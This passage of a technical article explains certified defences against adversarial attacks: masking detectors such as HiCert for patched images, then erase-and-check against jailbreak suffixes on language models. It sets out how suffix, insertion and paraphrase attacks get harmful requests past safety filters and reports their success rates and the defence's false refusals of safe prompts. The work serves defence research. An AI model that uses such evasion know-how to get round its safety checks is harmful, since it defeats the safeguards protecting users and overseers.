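The third column is needed to interpret HiCert's results. When HiCert certifies a correctly classified image that simple agreement doesn't, at least one masked copy of the image disagrees, so HiCert refuses the image even when nobody has attacked it. HiCert also refuses images whose copies all agree but with low confidence. At τ = 0.8, the share of images that are both certified and usable therefore falls from 69.3% to 42.4%. No setting of τ can raise this share above the figure for simple agreement, and at τ = 1 HiCert certifies every image but also refuses every image.

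HiCert's certified rates are therefore not comparable with those of Minority Reports and PatchGuard++, which count a clean image as certified only if the detector accepts it. When misclassified images are included, HiCert's false positive rate at τ = 0.8 is 57%, compared with 24% for simple agreement.

HiCert makes more sense where letting a dangerous image through is much worse than refusing a harmless one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a luggage scanner and a revolver that someone has decorated so that the classifier labels it a tin opener. Under simple agreement, a picture of the revolver might go to a human inspector when clean but pass automatically once patched. HiCert prevents this for the images it certifies, including many that the classifier gets wrong even without a patch. Simple agreement almost never certifies such images. Of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images, only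 one had masked copies that all got the true label.

Images without a certificate are vulnerable in practice. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images from each dataset with patches designed to fool only the classifier, and checked after every step whether the detector flagged the result. On ImageNet, simple agreement missed at least one attack on more than a quarter of the images. With a 32-pixel patch, the attack succeeded on almost all the images that simple agreement couldn't certify. An attack that also targeted the detector could only have succeeded more often.

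On CIFAR-100 with a 2.4% patch, HiCert at τ = 0.8 certified 88.4% of images, compared with 75.0% for simple agreement. On traffic signs with a 2% patch, the figures were 91.7% and 74.3%.

Some images remain hard to certify because the mask covers the part that identifies the object, and the classifier then gives a different label that is reasonable for what is still visible. A combination lock looks like a padlock when its dial is covered, and the classifier labelled it as one with 95% confidence. It labelled a photograph of a flagpole beside a church "church" with 96% confidence when the mask covered the flag.

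### Larger patches, other shapes and several patches

The proofs require at least one mask to cover the whole patch, so the owner has to know the patch's largest possible size and its possible shapes in advance. With the 36 masks described above, a 40-pixel patch that starts 30 pixels from the edge runs past the end of the first mask and begins before the second. Every masked copy then contains part of the patch, so the guarantee no longer applies.

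The owner can prepare for larger patches by using larger masks, but these hide more of the object. When the patch grew from 16 pixels on each side to 112, which covers a quarter of the image, the share of ImageNet images that simple agreement certified fell from 71.7% to about 47%. HiCert certified 82.1% of images at the smaller patch size and retained more than 90% of that share at the larger one.

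Two patches require two masks at once. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs to test. Zhou and colleagues tried several arrangements with the same total area, 1% of the image:

| Patches | Certified by HiCert | False alarms on correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 82.0% | 47.1% |
| One rectangle of any shape | 81.1% | 55.6% |
| Two squares | 80.2% | 61.2% |

The certified share barely changes, but false alarms rise considerably. A detector built for one patch provides no guarantee against two patches in opposite corners, and masking does not protect against a faint change to every pixel.

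### Erasing the end of a prompt

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply if the attacker adds the right string of nonsense to the end. According to Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) could reduce the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 handled safely to 16%. Their defence, erase-and-check, treats the suffix much as a masking detector treats a patch:

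1. Run a safety filter, which labels text as harmful or safe, on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Refuse the prompt if the filter labelled any of these versions harmful.

Suppose someone asks for instructions for committing fraud and adds six nonsense tokens. With d = 10, the filter checks 11 versions, and the one with six tokens erased is the original request. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, erase-and-check refuses the prompt, whatever the six tokens were.

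The guarantee is therefore only as good as the filter on unaltered harmful prompts. For a harmful prompt P and any suffix α of at most d tokens,

chance of refusing P + α ≥ chance that the filter flags P.

The filter in erase-and-check doesn't need to withstand attacks on its own. Kumar and colleagues trained a small language model, DistilBERT, as a filter. It recognised all 120 harmful test prompts, but missed every one when an attack added 12 tokens. Erase-and-check with the same filter has a certified detection rate of 100% against any suffix of up to d tokens. With Llama 2, which they only instructed to act as a filter, the certified rate was 92%.

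The 100% comes from only 120 test prompts, drawn from the same collection as the 400 used to train DistilBERT. Even for prompts of that kind, a perfect score on 120 is consistent with missing about 2% of them. DistilBERT could do much worse on requests of a different kind.

Erase-and-check can refuse a prompt if the filter flags even one version as harmful, because an attacker has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. A majority vote would require the filter to flag more than half of the same versions. Kumar and colleagues prove that such a vote could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

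### The cost of insertions

An attacker can also put the extra text in the middle of the request. The defender then has to erase every possible block of up to d tokens. The number of versions depends on the length of the prompt, n, as well as on d. For a prompt of 35 tokens and d = 20, the counts are:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Growth in the number of versions | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
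| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | nd | 511 |
| In two blocks, each up to 20 tokens | (nd)² | more than 55,000 |
| Scattered, up to 20 in total | n^d | about 29 billion |

With DistilBERT as the filter, checking for one inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds with two tokens, 4.6 seconds with four and 28 seconds with six. The safe prompts in these tests averaged about 14 tokens, so erasing 20 or 30 tokens usually erased the whole prompt. Longer prompts would take more time.

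Kumar and colleagues also propose faster methods without the guarantee. One checks only a random sample of the erased versions of a prompt. With a 30% sample, it detected more than 90% of prompts with a 20-token suffix, although the sample contained the original request only about 30% of the time. Erasing part of a nonsense suffix evidently often stops it from working. But the attack targeted only the filter without erasure, and a suffix designed to keep working after partial erasure could bring the detection rate much closer to 30%.

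### False alarms on safe prompts

Part of a harmless request can look harmful. For example, erasing the end of "How do I kill a process that has frozen?" leaves "How do I kill". Each extra version the filter checks is another chance for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would wrongly flag 2% of safe prompts and 511 checks would flag 40%. Real errors aren't independent, since the versions overlap, but more checks still lead to more false alarms.

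In Kumar and colleagues' tests, erase-and-check wrongly flagged at most 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT when it erased tokens only from the end. For insertions, DistilBERT still wrongly flagged less than 2%, probably because its training had included fragments of safe prompts. Llama 2's accuracy fell so quickly that the researchers stopped at 12 erased tokens.

Their safe prompts were easy, though. ChatGPT wrote them, and typical examples ask about solar energy or the life of Marie Curie. *SoK* (2026), a survey of defences against attacks of this kind, used the safe half of XSTest, which contains prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. A Llama 3.1 model refused 46.8% of these prompts with erase-and-check and 8.0% without it. Ordinary users' prompts probably fall between the two test sets in difficulty.

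### Longer additions and reworded requests

An attacker who knows that d is 20 can add 21 tokens. A larger sticker is easier for people to notice, but a longer prompt has almost no downside for the attacker. The owner can raise d with little extra computation if the added text can only come at the end, but not if it can be anywhere.

Rewording is a more basic problem, because the proof requires the original harmful request to appear word for word in the prompt. If the attacker paraphrases the request, hides it in a story or splits it into innocent-looking questions, erasing tokens may never produce a version that the filter flags. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested attacks that work through meaning rather than added nonsense, and found that deleting up to half of the prompt made no difference.

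*SoK* ran nine attacks against Llama 3.1 defended by erase-and-check. Three never succeeded, and the other six succeeded between 18% and 46% of the time.
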